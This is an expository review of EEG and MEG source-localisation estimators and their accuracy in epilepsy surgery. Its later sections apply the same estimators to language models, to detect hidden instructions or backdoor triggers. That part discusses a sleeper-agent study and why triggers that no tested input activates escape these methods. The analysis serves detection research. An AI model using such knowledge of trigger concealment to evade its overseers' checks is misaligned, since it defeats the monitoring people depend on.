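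The team then examined connectivity, the degree to which activity at two places varies together. Cross-talk is a serious problem here because an estimate that mixes two neighbouring sources makes them look connected even if they are independent, and MEG did overstate connectivity. When the researchers measured whether the strength of activity at two contacts rose and fell together, the pattern of connections from MEG had a median correlation of 0.37 with the pattern from the electrodes inside the brain.

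Cross-talk has no time delay, so one remedy is to ignore any relation between two signals that has none. This reduced the correlation to 0.23, perhaps partly because some real connections have no measurable delay either. A similar correction to a measure based on the timing of individual waves left almost no agreement (0.02). In every patient, the first two correlations were higher than chance. But the test for chance shuffled the contacts, which destroys the natural similarity between neighbours. Afnan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would preserve this similarity.

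### Deep activity

Afnan and colleagues found larger errors for deeper sources, with a correlation of −0.73 between the error and the source's distance from the centre of the head. In one patient, discharges began at the innermost contact of an electrode in the right temporal lobe. About 40 milliseconds later they peaked a few contacts further out, in the parahippocampal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and they also spread to contacts near the surface. The MEG sensors detected the discharges only once they involved both deep and shallow sites. On the MEG map, the peak appeared at a shallow contact 28.3 mm from the true peak.

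The team used depth weighting, but in their earlier work false activity near the surface had persisted despite it. They conclude that even for a large discharge, it is difficult to tell whether the source is only deep or both deep and shallow. The ghost-source example has the same ambiguity.

*Subcortical electrophysiological activity is detectable with high-density EEG source imaging* (Seeber, Cantonas and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence that scalp EEG contains signals from below the cortex. Two of the four patients had Tourette syndrome and two had obsessive-compulsive disorder; none had epilepsy. To treat them with electrical stimulation, surgeons had implanted electrodes in the thalamus, a relay centre in the middle of the brain, or the nucleus accumbens, a small structure involved in reward. The wires remained outside the head for two or three days after surgery,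 so the researchers could record from these electrodes and 256 scalp electrodes at the same time.

The patients rested with their eyes closed for five minutes while Seeber and colleagues tracked changes in the strength of the alpha rhythm, at 8 to 10 cycles a second, at the deep electrodes. They then used the scalp EEG to estimate these changes at about 5,000 points in the brain. They used LAURA, a linear estimator that, like minimum norm, spreads activity over many locations. In the three patients with a clear alpha rhythm at the deep electrodes, the recorded changes correlated significantly with those estimated in nearby deep structures. The best-matching point was 14.8 to 23.5 mm from the electrode.

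Those distances are large compared with the structures involved. In the patient with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, the best match was in the putamen, a neighbouring structure. In one patient with electrodes in the thalamus, the best match was sometimes in the putamen or the pallidum. The scoring method also made the results look better. The researchers measured the distance to the closest significant deep cluster on the same side of the head, ignored any peaks elsewhere, and set negative correlations to zero.

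Seeber and colleagues used the signal from the electrodes inside the brain to find its match in the scalp EEG, but someone looking for an unknown deep source wouldn't have that signal. An ordinary map of the same recording would show the strongest activity at each moment, and with the eyes closed that is usually the alpha rhythm of the cortex at the back of the head.

That cortical rhythm could also explain part of the match. The thalamus and cortex exchange signals, so their alpha rhythms may strengthen and weaken together, and cortical activity leaks into estimates at deep locations. Seeber and colleagues reply that the correlations were highest at a delay of about zero, as expected if the signal from a deep source reaches the scalp instantly, whereas signals take time to travel between the thalamus and cortex. But the curves they compared change over seconds, so a delay of a few hundredths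 of a second would barely affect the correlations. They make a better argument from earlier research, which found that alpha rhythms in different parts of the cortex match one another more closely than they match the thalamus. One deep electrode also had no clear alpha rhythm, and its signal matched nothing significantly.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that deep activity can be detected from the scalp than that it can be located precisely, and it did not test sLORETA or dSPM. The injected-pulse results for those two methods do not show how well they locate deep brain activity, because no stimulated contact in Localize-MI was more than 64 mm from the nearest scalp electrode and every pulse was far stronger than a typical brain response.

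## Results in epilepsy surgery patients

Electrodes inside the brain record from only a few places, but surgery tests a whole piece of tissue at once. If surgeons remove part of the brain and the patient's seizures stop, that part must have contained something the seizures depended on. The epileptogenic zone is the smallest region whose removal would end the seizures. No scan or recording shows it directly, so neurologists can only infer its position from the results of surgery.

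Researchers usually test source maps on patients who have already had surgery. They take the EEG or MEG recorded before surgery, average the discharges that look alike, and compute a map. They compare the map's highest point with the tissue the surgeon removed, and check whether the patient was still having seizures a year or more later.

### Scoring a map against an operation

Sharma, Seeck and Beniczky (2019), in *Accuracy of Interictal and Ictal Electric and Magnetic Source Imaging*, sort operated patients into four groups:

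| | Seizures stopped | Seizures continued |
|---|---|---|
| Peak inside the removed tissue | True positive | False positive |
| Peak outside the removed tissue | False negative | True negative |

Sensitivity is the share of seizure-free patients whose peak was inside the removed tissue. Specificity is the share of patients with continuing seizures whose peak was outside it.

A high sensitivity is easy to achieve if surgeons remove a lot of tissue. Suppose a program ignores the EEG and picks one of ten equal areas of the brain at random for each of 100 patients. Surgery stops seizures in 60 patients but not in the other 40. The table shows the expected results if the surgeon removes one, four or eight areas.

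| Areas removed | Peak inside, seizures stopped (of 60) | Peak inside, seizures continued (of 40) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 48 | 32 | 80% | 20% |

With eight areas removed, random choice has a sensitivity of 80 per cent. But its sensitivity and specificity always add up to 100 per cent, so a source map is informative about the outcome only if the map's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100 per cent.

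The four labels also imply more about a map's accuracy than an operation can show. In a true negative, the surgeon may have missed a source that the map showed, or the map and the surgeon may both have been wrong. In a false positive, the map may be correct, but the patient may have a second source of seizures or the surgeon may have removed too little tissue. Even a true positive only places the source somewhere in the removed tissue, which can be several centimetres across.

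### Pooled results

Sharma and her co-authors combined 48 studies with 1,152 operated patients, all published by May 2018:

| | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG between seizures | 515 | 81% | 45% |
| EEG during seizures | 159 | 90% | 47% |
| MEG between seizures | 440 | 77% | 54% |
| MEG during seizures | 38 | 74% | 21% |

The two figures add up to well over 100 per cent in the first three rows. MEG during seizures did no better than chance, but this result comes from only 38 people, because few patients have a seizure during their short time in the machine.

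Suppose again that surgery stops the seizures of 60 patients in 100. The figures for EEG recorded between seizures then imply that about 69 per cent of patients whose peak was inside the removed tissue would be seizure-free, compared with 39 per cent of those whose peak was outside. That difference is useful, but about 31 per cent of the patients whose peak was inside would still have seizures.

*Diagnostic accuracy of interictal source imaging in presurgical epilepsy evaluation* (Mouthaan et al., 2019) used stricter criteria and kept only 11 studies. The reviewers found similar figures, with 82 per cent sensitivity and 53 per cent specificity, but judged none of the studies free from bias. Most included only patients who had surgery, let the source map influence the operation, or left out unclear maps. When the reviewers counted unclear maps as disagreements, sensitivity fell.

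The larger review gives no separate pooled figure for sLORETA or dSPM, because the studies in each row used various estimators.

### Averaged discharges in 44 patients

In *High-Density EEG Source Localisation of averaged interictal epileptic Discharges*, Vorderwülbecke, Carboni and colleagues (2025) published recordings from 44 patients so that other researchers could test their own methods. Each patient had an EEG with 257 electrodes before a first operation in Geneva. The team averaged each patient's discharges, typically about 28, and mapped the result with LAURA, the linear estimator that Seeber and colleagues used to look for deep activity.

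A year after surgery, 30 patients had a good outcome. Of these, 28 had no seizures at all and two had only auras, the sensations that can precede a seizure. The team divided the brain into 38 areas and counted a peak as correct if it fell in an area that the surgery had affected:

| | Good outcome | Seizures continued |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in an affected area | 25 | 7 |
| Peak elsewhere | 5 | 7 |

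The sensitivity is 25 out of 30, or 83 per cent, and the specificity is 7 out of 14, or 50 per cent. The right-hand column has only 14 patients, so each patient changes the specificity by 7 percentage points.

Sensitivity was 100 per cent and specificity 38 per cent for operations on the temporal lobe, compared with 55 and 67 per cent for operations elsewhere. Temporal lobe operations often remove a large part of the lobe, so the estimated source is more likely to fall within the removed area whether or not the operation works. But the sum of the two figures is still higher for the temporal lobe (138 against 122), so the size of the removed area cannot explain the whole difference.

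A stricter rule, which required the peak to be within 10 mm of the removed tissue, lowered sensitivity to 67 per cent and specificity to 43 per cent. Both sets of results come from 204 electrodes, because the team left out those over the cheeks and neck. When they used all 257, the peak was within 10 mm in half of each group (15 of the 30 patients with a good outcome and 7 of the other 14), so the rule did not distinguish the two groups.

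The team chose 204 electrodes and the moment halfway up the rising slope of the discharge because these choices had given the best accuracy in an earlier analysis of almost the same patients. Accuracy would probably be somewhat lower in new patients.

### sLORETA against two other estimators

*Source localization of epileptic spikes using Multiple Sparse Priors* (Fernandez-Corazza, Feng and colleagues, 2020) tested sLORETA directly on 256-electrode EEG from fifteen patients who became seizure-free after surgery, and compared it with two other methods. The first, multiple sparse priors (MSP), builds a map from 400 small candidate patches, weighting each according to the data. The second, coherent maximum entropy on the mean (cMEM), is a version of the method that Afnan and colleagues tested against implanted electrodes.

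A neurosurgeon outlined the removed tissue on each patient's scan. sLORETA and MSP each estimated a location inside this outline or within 5 mm of it in 12 patients, and cMEM did so in 10. The team then replaced the outlines with the borders of standard brain areas, in case the hand-drawn edges were inaccurate. sLORETA stayed at 12, but MSP and cMEM rose to 13, so the ranking of the methods depended on which borders the team used.

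Because the sample is so small, the success rate of 12 out of 15 patients has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 96 per cent. The study cannot measure specificity because every patient became seizure-free. A method that always pointed to the part of the brain where surgeons operate most often might also have scored well.

The sLORETA maps were more spread out than the others and required a choice of α. For each patient, the team tried nine values between 0.0001 and 10,000 and kept the one whose strongest sources best reproduced the EEG. A hospital could do this before an operation because it does not use the surgical result.

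The results were sensitive to uncertainty about the head model, as they were with injected pulses. Changing the conductivity of the scalp or skull by 15 per cent increased sLORETA's error in 4 of the 12 patients in whom it had located the source well. In one of the three patients in whom it had failed, some of these changes reduced the error, and at least one moved the estimate into the removed tissue.

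### Minimum norm, dSPM and sLORETA on MEG

Pellegrino, Hedrich and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy and spatial properties of distributed magnetic source imaging techniques*, tested all three estimators and cMEM on 206 averaged discharges from 28 patients. Two specialists drew the presumed focus on each patient's cortex without seeing the source maps. The table gives the median distance in millimetres from the source map's peak to the nearest edge of that focus. A peak inside the focus counts as zero.

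| | All 28 patients | 7 seizure-free patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm, depth-weighted | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| dSPM | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| sLORETA | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| cMEM | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average of the four maps | 0 | 3.5 |

These distances are much smaller than the errors of about 2 cm found with implanted electrodes, largely because they are measured to an area instead of a point. Two maps of the same discharge can therefore both have a distance of zero but peak in different places. The peaks from different methods were typically more than 2 cm apart.

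sLORETA was significantly more accurate than dSPM across the 206 discharges. But some patients contributed many more discharges than others, and when the team gave each patient equal weight, the median distance was zero for every method and the differences were no longer significant. The average of the four maps did best overall, by a few millimetres.

Minimum norm may have done well partly because of the choice of patients. The study left out people whose seizures began in the inner part of the temporal lobe, where sources are deep and the corrections in dSPM and sLORETA should help most. Depth weighting had also removed some of minimum norm's bias towards the surface.

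The presumed focus was uncertain. For seven patients it was based on a visible lesion, without surgery or implanted electrodes to confirm it. Eighteen patients had surgery, but only seven became seizure-free. Those seven provide the strongest test in the study.

cMEM placed less activity outside the focus than any other method. After the team removed everything below 30 per cent of each map's maximum, the cMEM maps covered on average between 188 and 636 fewer of the 8,000 points on the cortex than the others. Several members of the team had helped develop cMEM, although other groups have also found that sLORETA exaggerates the size of a source. Clean data did not always prevent large errors. In one patient with a source near the midline, the peak could fall in the wrong half of the brain even when the signal was strong.

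### Does a better estimator help surgical patients?

In *Linear distributed inverse solutions for interictal eeg source localisation*, Carboni, Brunet and colleagues (2022) compared six linear estimators on the 30 Geneva patients with good outcomes. LORETA and LAURA were the most accurate, ahead of sLORETA, eLORETA and two forms of minimum norm. In theory, sLORETA and eLORETA should have had an advantage over the other linear methods, because they locate a single noiseless source exactly. LORETA and LAURA also had substantially smaller errors in the team's simulations once noise exceeded 10 per cent. Christoph Michel, a co-author, had helped develop both LORETA and LAURA, so the comparison was not fully independent.

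This ranking conflicts with the simulations by Grech and colleagues, in which sLORETA usually beat LORETA. *Distributed source analysis of magnetoencephalography using a volume head model* cites those simulations, along with work by Hauk and colleagues, as its reason for choosing sLORETA to locate epileptic tissue before surgery. Sharma and her co-authors cite several large patient studies that found no significant difference between estimators. The surgical evidence therefore does not establish a best method. If the estimators differ by a few millimetres, most of those differences will be undetectable when the target is the size of a surgical cavity.

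### What an operation cannot confirm

Most source maps show discharges that occur between seizures, and these may arise outside the tissue where seizures begin. A map can therefore locate a discharge correctly and still be counted as wrong. The pooled results fit this explanation, since EEG sensitivity was significantly higher during seizures than between them, even though movement and rapid spread make seizures harder to map.

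Surgery may also stop seizures without removing the source of the discharges, because seizures often involve a network of connected areas. Fernandez-Corazza and colleagues consider this unlikely in most of their patients, because sources placed at the estimated locations reproduced the measured EEG well. That is weak evidence, because a misplaced source could also fit the readings in the injected-pulse tests.

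Operated patients are also a selected group. Doctors recommend surgery mainly when the symptoms, scans and recordings point to the same place, and a source map is more likely to be right in such patients. *Ictal EEG source imaging in presurgical evaluation* (Beniczky, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2016) gives an idea of the size of this effect, reporting that maps of seizure activity were 73 per cent accurate overall but 86 per cent accurate among patients who had surgery.

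If the surgical team saw the map beforehand, it may have affected where they cut. The peak would then be more likely to lie inside the removed tissue, even if the map was wrong. A trial could avoid this by keeping the map from the surgeons, but that would withhold information that might help the patient.

### How doctors use the maps

Doctors combine a source map with the patient's symptoms, video recordings of seizures, an MRI scan and often positron emission tomography (PET), which shows where the brain is using unusually little sugar. If it is still unclear where the seizures begin, the map can help the team decide where to implant electrodes.

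In Lyon, Bouet, Hermier and colleagues (2026) enrolled 101 adults with drug-resistant epilepsy to measure what MEG adds to the two scans, and reported the results in *Magnetoencephalographic source imaging improves localization of the epileptogenic zone*. Doctors implanted electrodes in 73 of the patients, and 47 of these went on to have surgery. Three others had surgery without implanted electrodes. The team mapped discharges with its own method, not sLORETA or dSPM.

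MEG produced a usable map in only about 55 per cent of the patients with implanted electrodes, because the others had no discharges during the recording. In about 55 per cent of patients with a usable map, MEG found at least one area of seizure onset that MRI had missed. In about a third of patients with a usable map, or somewhat less than a fifth of all those with implanted electrodes, it found at least one that both MRI and PET had missed. In 7 to 10 per cent of usable maps, MEG pointed to areas outside the region it was meant to identify.

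The study reports a specificity of 98 per cent for MEG, about twice the figures in the reviews, but it calculates specificity over areas of the brain instead of patients. The team divided each brain into 36 areas, and usually two or three of them were involved in seizure onset. A map that wrongly marked two areas in every patient would still have a specificity of about 94 per cent. Two other results are more informative. MEG detected 62 per cent of the areas where seizures began, and 74 per cent of the areas it marked were correct.

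Adding MEG to MRI and PET raised the share of onset areas found from 64 to 74 per cent, but lowered the share of marked areas that were correct from 75 to 69 per cent. In the team's statistical model, the three methods together were significantly better than any one alone, but not significantly better than MRI and PET together.

The doctors had also used the MEG results when choosing where to put the electrodes, which could make MEG look more accurate than it was. However, MEG had marked only 16 per cent of the areas the electrodes explored. Bouet and colleagues advise against using MEG alone to guide implantation.

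Agreement between different kinds of evidence is more reassuring than a source map alone. In *The role of magnetoencephalography in preoperative localization and postoperative outcome prediction*, a study of epilepsy at the back of the brain, 16 of 24 patients became seizure-free when MEG and MRI agreed, compared with 5 of 15 when they did not. Reinacher and colleagues (*Combined MRI morphometry and source imaging guide placement of stereo-EEG electrodes*, 2025) used source maps and computer analysis of MRI scans to plan electrode positions in patients with subtle or invisible lesions. They also found better surgical outcomes when several imaging methods agreed. Agreement between two source estimators is weaker support because both use the same recording. Beniczky and colleagues found that the location could be wrong even when all their estimators agreed.

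Surgical teams seldom decide a case on the maps alone, because they have other evidence to weigh. Hyppönen, Eronen and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical utility of semi–automated EEG electric source imaging of interictal discharges*, followed 40 patients at a Finnish hospital that routinely used automated source imaging. The maps substantially supported the treatment decision in 18 patients (45 per cent) and had no effect in 14 (35 per cent). The team could not judge their value in the other eight.

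The doctors gave more weight to maps that agreed with other findings. Of the 28 maps that agreed with the symptoms or scans, 17 supported the decision, compared with one of the seven that disagreed. Members of the team that had made the decisions gave these ratings, so the ratings measure how useful the doctors found the maps rather than whether the maps were correct. The map contributed substantially on its own in only one patient. It influenced the choice between implanting electrodes and continuing without surgery, and then changed the plan for where the electrodes would go.

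## Applying the same estimators to an artificial network

No published study appears to use minimum norm, dSPM or sLORETA to locate activity inside an artificial network. Searches for one mostly return studies that use a network to locate activity in the brain. For example, *Biophysics-informed deep operator learning for inverse problems* (2026) describes a network that converts readings from 204 MEG sensors into activity at 1,284 points on the cortex. In *Localized estimation of event-related neural source activity from simultaneous MEG-EEG* (2024), O'Reilly, Zhu and Sowman fixed the weights of a network's last layer to the lead field from a head model, then trained the other layers until the output matched EEG and MEG recordings of a person listening to syllables. The activations just before the last layer serve as estimates of the brain's sources.

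In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) took the closest published step towards using the estimators on a network itself. They studied how a language model completes facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They calculated a matrix of derivatives linking the hidden state at the musician's name to the final hidden state, which determines the next word. They then inverted this matrix to find the change in the earlier hidden state that would make the model answer "guitar". Because the full inverse can be unstable, they discarded the matrix's weakest components, much as Hämäläinen and Ilmoniemi did for MEG. However, they aimed to edit the model's answer rather than locate an unknown change.

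Other researchers have inverted networks for different reasons. *Target Propagation via Regularized Inversion* (2021) uses regularised inverses to train a network. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (Wang, Valavanis and colleagues, 2025) recovers a network's input from its output, but proves convergence only for single-layer networks and small amounts of noise. The correspondence set out here is therefore derived from the estimators' formulas, and nobody appears to have measured how well the estimators would work on a real model.

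### The Jacobian as the lead field

Suppose a tester runs a network twice, and the activations of one hidden layer differ slightly between the two runs. Write δh for the list of these differences, with one number per neuron, and δy for the resulting differences in the output. Then, approximately,

δy = Gδh

where G is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives with a row for each output and a column for each neuron. Each column gives the change in every output per unit of change in that neuron. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses this relation for a language model's logits, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses it for output probabilities. It has the same form as the equation for EEG and MEG, with G in place of the lead field K.

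The minimum-norm estimate of δh is therefore

Gᵀ(GGᵀ + αI)⁻¹δy

As before, T is the matrix that multiplies δy in this formula, and tᵢ is its row for neuron i. dSPM divides the estimate for neuron i by √(tᵢCtᵢᵀ), where C is the noise covariance of the outputs. sLORETA divides the same estimate by the square root of the i-th diagonal entry of TG.

The tester needs a reference run because G relates changes in the studied layer's activity to changes in the model's output. If a company deploys a public model with a hidden instruction, the reference could be the tester's own copy of the model with a harmless instruction of the same length. The comparison fails if the company has also altered the layers after the studied one, because G describes those layers.

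The EEG reference problem also has a counterpart in output probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, just as adding a constant to every electrode's potential leaves the differences between electrodes unchanged. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the average logarithm, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean across electrodes.

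The number of unknowns depends on what the tester already knows. Suppose a model with 40 layers and hidden states of 5,000 numbers processes a 100-token prompt. Its hidden states then contain 20 million activations. The model may produce 100,000 logits for the next token, but they all come from one final hidden state, so they supply at most 5,000 independent readings. That leaves at least 4,000 unknowns per reading, a slightly worse ratio than EEG with 32 electrodes and the finest map. If the tester knows the layer and the position, only 5,000 unknowns remain. For the last layer, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that complete output probabilities determine the hidden state up to a linear transformation.

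With 100,000 logits, G would have 500 million entries for a single layer and position. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) avoids building such a matrix. It multiplies any list of numbers by G or Gᵀ using automatic differentiation, the technique that computes derivatives during training. A computer could find the minimum-norm estimate from these products alone. The divisors for dSPM and sLORETA would take more computation, because every neuron has its own.

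Even a perfect record of the outputs does not reveal the layer where a change began. Suppose a fault at layer 5 alters the hidden states that leave layer 6. A fault at layer 6 that produced the same hidden states would give the same output, because the later layers receive nothing else. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) combines the activations of all hidden layers into one list and assigns columns of zeros to every layer except the last, because only the last hidden layer directly affects the output.

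### What noise, depth and distance would mean

A network given the same input twice returns the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the tester sees only text, the random choice of tokens adds noise. A token with a probability of 24 per cent would appear about 240 times in 1,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5. The linear approximation adds a deterministic error that grows with the size of the change.

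Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, cite a proof that no method can reliably solve an ill-posed problem unless it explicitly uses the size of the error in the data. In the minimum-norm formula, the error size enters through α. A tester with access to the weights could set α by making known changes to the activations and measuring the error in the linear prediction.

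dSPM has a further difficulty, because without noise its divisor is zero. *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements* (2026) describes the usual practice of estimating the noise from baseline data. For a language model, the baseline could be the changes in output that result from harmless rewordings of the prompt. A high dSPM value would then indicate a larger change than rewording usually produces.

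A source is "deep" for these estimators if its column in the lead field is short. In a network, a deep source is a neuron that has little effect on the output for the given input, whichever layer it is in. Moon calls the squared length of the column the neuron's observability. The minimum-norm estimate would tend to attribute a change to highly observable neurons, just as it attributes deep brain activity to the surface.

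In a brain, the length of a column of G has a physical meaning because source strengths have a physical unit, but a network's activations have no natural unit. Many networks use neurons that output the sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If someone divides such a neuron's activation by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives the same output for every input, but the neuron's column in G becomes ten times as long.

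If this happens to the deep source in the earlier two-sensor example, its column changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (5, 5). For readings of (2, 2), the minimum-norm estimate changes from 0.889 to 0.074 at each surface source and from 0.444 to 0.370 at the deep one. The peak therefore moves to the deep source, although the network behaves exactly as before. sLORETA peaks at the deep source in both versions because the readings are an exact multiple of its column.

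The probabilistic version of the estimate, SGᵀ(GSGᵀ + C)⁻¹δy, avoids this problem if S describes how much the activations actually vary. Shrinking a neuron's activations tenfold also shrinks their standard deviation tenfold, and the two effects cancel. Researchers have to assume S for a brain, but anyone with a network's weights can measure it by running the network on ordinary text.

A measured S would also favour states that the network enters. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) treats these states as a curved surface within the space of all possible activations, and separates the directions in the Jacobian that run along the surface from those that leave it. The smallest change that fits the outputs may lead to a state off the surface, which the network never enters. But an anomaly may also lie off the surface. If a hidden trigger produces a state that ordinary text never does, S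 will assign that state almost no variance, and the estimator will attribute its effects to more common states.

Distance is the hardest idea to transfer. Neurons in an ordinary layer have no spatial order, because shuffling them along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. The peak of an sLORETA map would be just the largest number in a list, and localisation error could not be measured in millimetres. LORETA could not be used, because it penalises differences between neighbours.

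Researchers can train a network to have a spatial layout. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) placed the 784 units of each layer on a 28-by-28 grid and trained the model to make nearby units behave alike. They set the spacing to 1 mm and blurred the activations to imitate a brain scan. A localisation error in that model could be measured in millimetres, but only because they assigned a spacing to the grid. The layout slightly worsened next-token prediction, raising cross-entropy loss from 2.966 to 3.075. In *Topoformer*, Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) created a layout through local connections, and their model averaged 75.3 on a set of language tests, compared with 76.9 for a similar model without a layout.

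In an ordinary network, the angle between two neurons' columns of G is a more useful measure of the distance between them. If the columns are nearly parallel, the neurons' effects on the output are hard to tell apart. A network may also spread one concept over many neurons, so the candidate sources could be directions in activation space instead of single neurons. The column for a direction v is Gv, and the estimators' formulas stay the same.

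### A second query can separate two explanations

Suppose G is the original two-sensor lead field, with rows (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). The sensors are now two outputs, and the sources are three hidden units. Increasing both unit 1 and unit 2 by 1 raises each output by 2, as does increasing unit 3 by 4. dSPM and sLORETA peak at unit 3 in either case, and that peak is a ghost if units 1 and 2 are responsible.

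Now suppose a later neuron acts as a gate between unit 2 and the second output. The gate is open for the first input but firmly closed for another. Unit 2 then has no effect on the output, and the rows of G become (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0.5). The two explanations predict different changes:

| | Units 1 and 2 rise by 1 | Unit 3 rises by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First input | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Second input | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |

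The second output shows which explanation is right. Together, the queries give four readings for three unknowns, and the pattern (1, 1, −4), which had no effect on the outputs in the first query, changes them by (0, −2) in the second. With α at 0 and both queries combined, the ghost disappears because minimum norm, dSPM and sLORETA all return zero for any inactive unit.

This works only if the shift is the same for both inputs. Suppose unit 3 rises by 4 on the first input, and only unit 1 rises, by 1, on the second. The outputs change by (2, 2) and then by (2, 0), as if units 1 and 2 had each risen by 1 both times. The estimators would fit all four readings perfectly and give the wrong answer for both inputs. This is a realistic danger with hidden triggers, which change a model's activity on some inputs and not others. The tester would have to vary the rest of the prompt while leaving the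 trigger in place, possibly without knowing what it is.

A head's lead field depends on anatomy and sensor positions, so it barely changes during a recording. A tester can try as many inputs on a model as time and money allow, and each may open or close different gates. But more queries will not help if a unit's path to the output is closed for every input, or if two units always affect the output in the same proportion.

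### When no inverse problem remains

To interpret the second query, the tester has to know G for both inputs. Software can calculate G almost exactly from the weights and the input, without the uncertainty that the skull adds to a head's lead field. But this calculation also produces every activation, so the tester can read δh directly instead of estimating it.

| What the tester has | G | Activations |
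|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outputs and weights, but only part of the input | Known approximately | Unknown |
| Weights and the whole input | Known | Known |

Source imaging most resembles the case where the tester has the weights but only part of the input, as when a company runs a public model with an undisclosed instruction. Even then, it might be easier to try likely instructions on another copy of the model and compare the outputs. A tester who has only the outputs is worse off than a neurologist, who at least has a forward model.

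Knowing every activation in a network is not enough to tell what each one does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They could read the state of all 3,510 transistors, and they removed the transistors one at a time to see whether the chip could still start three video games, including Donkey Kong. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but they were not specialised for it. They carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the game needs.

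### A lead field that changes with the input

The gate that makes the second query useful also limits the range over which G is accurate. EEG and MEG signals add up, so K holds for both weak and strong sources, but G holds only for small changes around one input. Suppose the gate's activation is 0.5 and unit 2 falls by 1. The activation can't fall below zero, so the second output drops by 1 instead of the 2 that G predicts. From that drop, a tester relying on G would conclude that unit 2 had fallen by only 0.5.

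Hernandez and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-J, an older language model. Their averaged Jacobian underestimated how much the final hidden state changed, so they multiplied it by 2.25. They tested the resulting linear rule on 47 kinds of relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. For 48 per cent of the relations, the rule gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6 per cent of the time, although GPT-J correctly named 69 chief executives.

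G also changes with the input. In Moon's small test networks, changing the input could make some neurons almost unresponsive and shift the most influential activity to others. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes a model's nonlinear steps at their values for one input. This gives a linear system that reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly, but only for that input.

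Averaging over many inputs does not solve this. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts to find the words that a hidden state tends to make a model produce. It works forwards from known activations, so it does not solve an inverse problem. The averaging is meant to separate a model's general tendency to mention a concept from its use of that concept in one context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average need not resemble any individual Jacobian, and that it favours directions whose effects are similar across contexts. An anomaly that acts in only a few contexts could therefore largely disappear from the average.

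Another option is to recalculate the Jacobian after every small step. Pattichis and colleagues do this in one of their two methods, which starts from a random image and takes steps with essentially the same form as a regularised minimum-norm estimate. They applied it to two networks that recognise handwritten digits with 95.7 and 99.8 per cent accuracy. The resulting images looked random, yet the networks gave each at least a 90 per cent probability of being the chosen digit. The method handled the nonlinearity and fitted the output closely, but the answer was still far from unique. However, Pattichis and colleagues were reconstructing inputs rather than hidden activity, and their networks had only ten outputs. A language model's complete logits would constrain the answer much more.

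### Faults that no tested input triggers

If no tested input activates a fault, δh and δy are both zero, and all three estimators return a map of zeros. Neurologists have the same problem when a patient has no discharges during the recording, as often happened in the Lyon study. But discharges recur on their own, so a longer recording may capture one, whereas a hidden trigger may never appear unless someone types it.

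In the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, the trigger was the year 2024, which a tester could easily include by chance. But a trigger of five arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than 10²³ possible forms. At a million queries a second, a tester would need a century to try one in 100 million of them. The model's weights encode its response to the trigger before anyone uses it, but these estimators can locate only activity that has already affected an output.

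## What a model's outputs reveal about its hidden states

The last step of a language model has many more readings (the logits) than unknowns (the numbers in the hidden state), the reverse of EEG. The step is logits = Wh, where h is the rescaled final hidden state and W is a fixed matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues give a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and cite an estimate of about 4,600 numbers for its hidden state. That is about 22 readings per unknown, whereas even a high-density EEG has about 40 unknowns per reading.

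### Solving for the final hidden state

Write wᵢ for row i of W, pᵢ for the probability of token i, and Z for the sum that the model divides by to turn logits into probabilities. Then

log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − log Z

A user who sees only the probabilities does not know Z, but it is the same for every token. Subtracting the log probability of one reference token r removes it:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h

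Every other token supplies one linear equation, and h follows from as many independent equations as it has entries.

Suppose the hidden state h has two entries and the vocabulary has four tokens, whose rows in the output matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The model returns probabilities of 23.7, 8.7, 64.4 and 3.2 per cent. Subtracting the natural logarithm of the last probability from those of the others gives 2, 1 and 3. The first two numbers are the entries of h, and the third confirms them because it equals their sum, as the row (1, 1) requires.

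Someone who does not know W cannot recover the final hidden state from the probabilities. A hidden state of (4, 2) would give the same probabilities if every entry of W were half as large. More generally, for any invertible matrix B, the state Bh and the matrix WB⁻¹ produce the same logits as h and W. Complete probabilities therefore determine the final hidden state only up to an unknown linear map. They can show whether two prompts lead to the same final state, but not which neuron is active.

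*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions that exclude degenerate cases, two models with the same behaviour have final-layer states related by an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. Their earlier layers may still compute those states differently.

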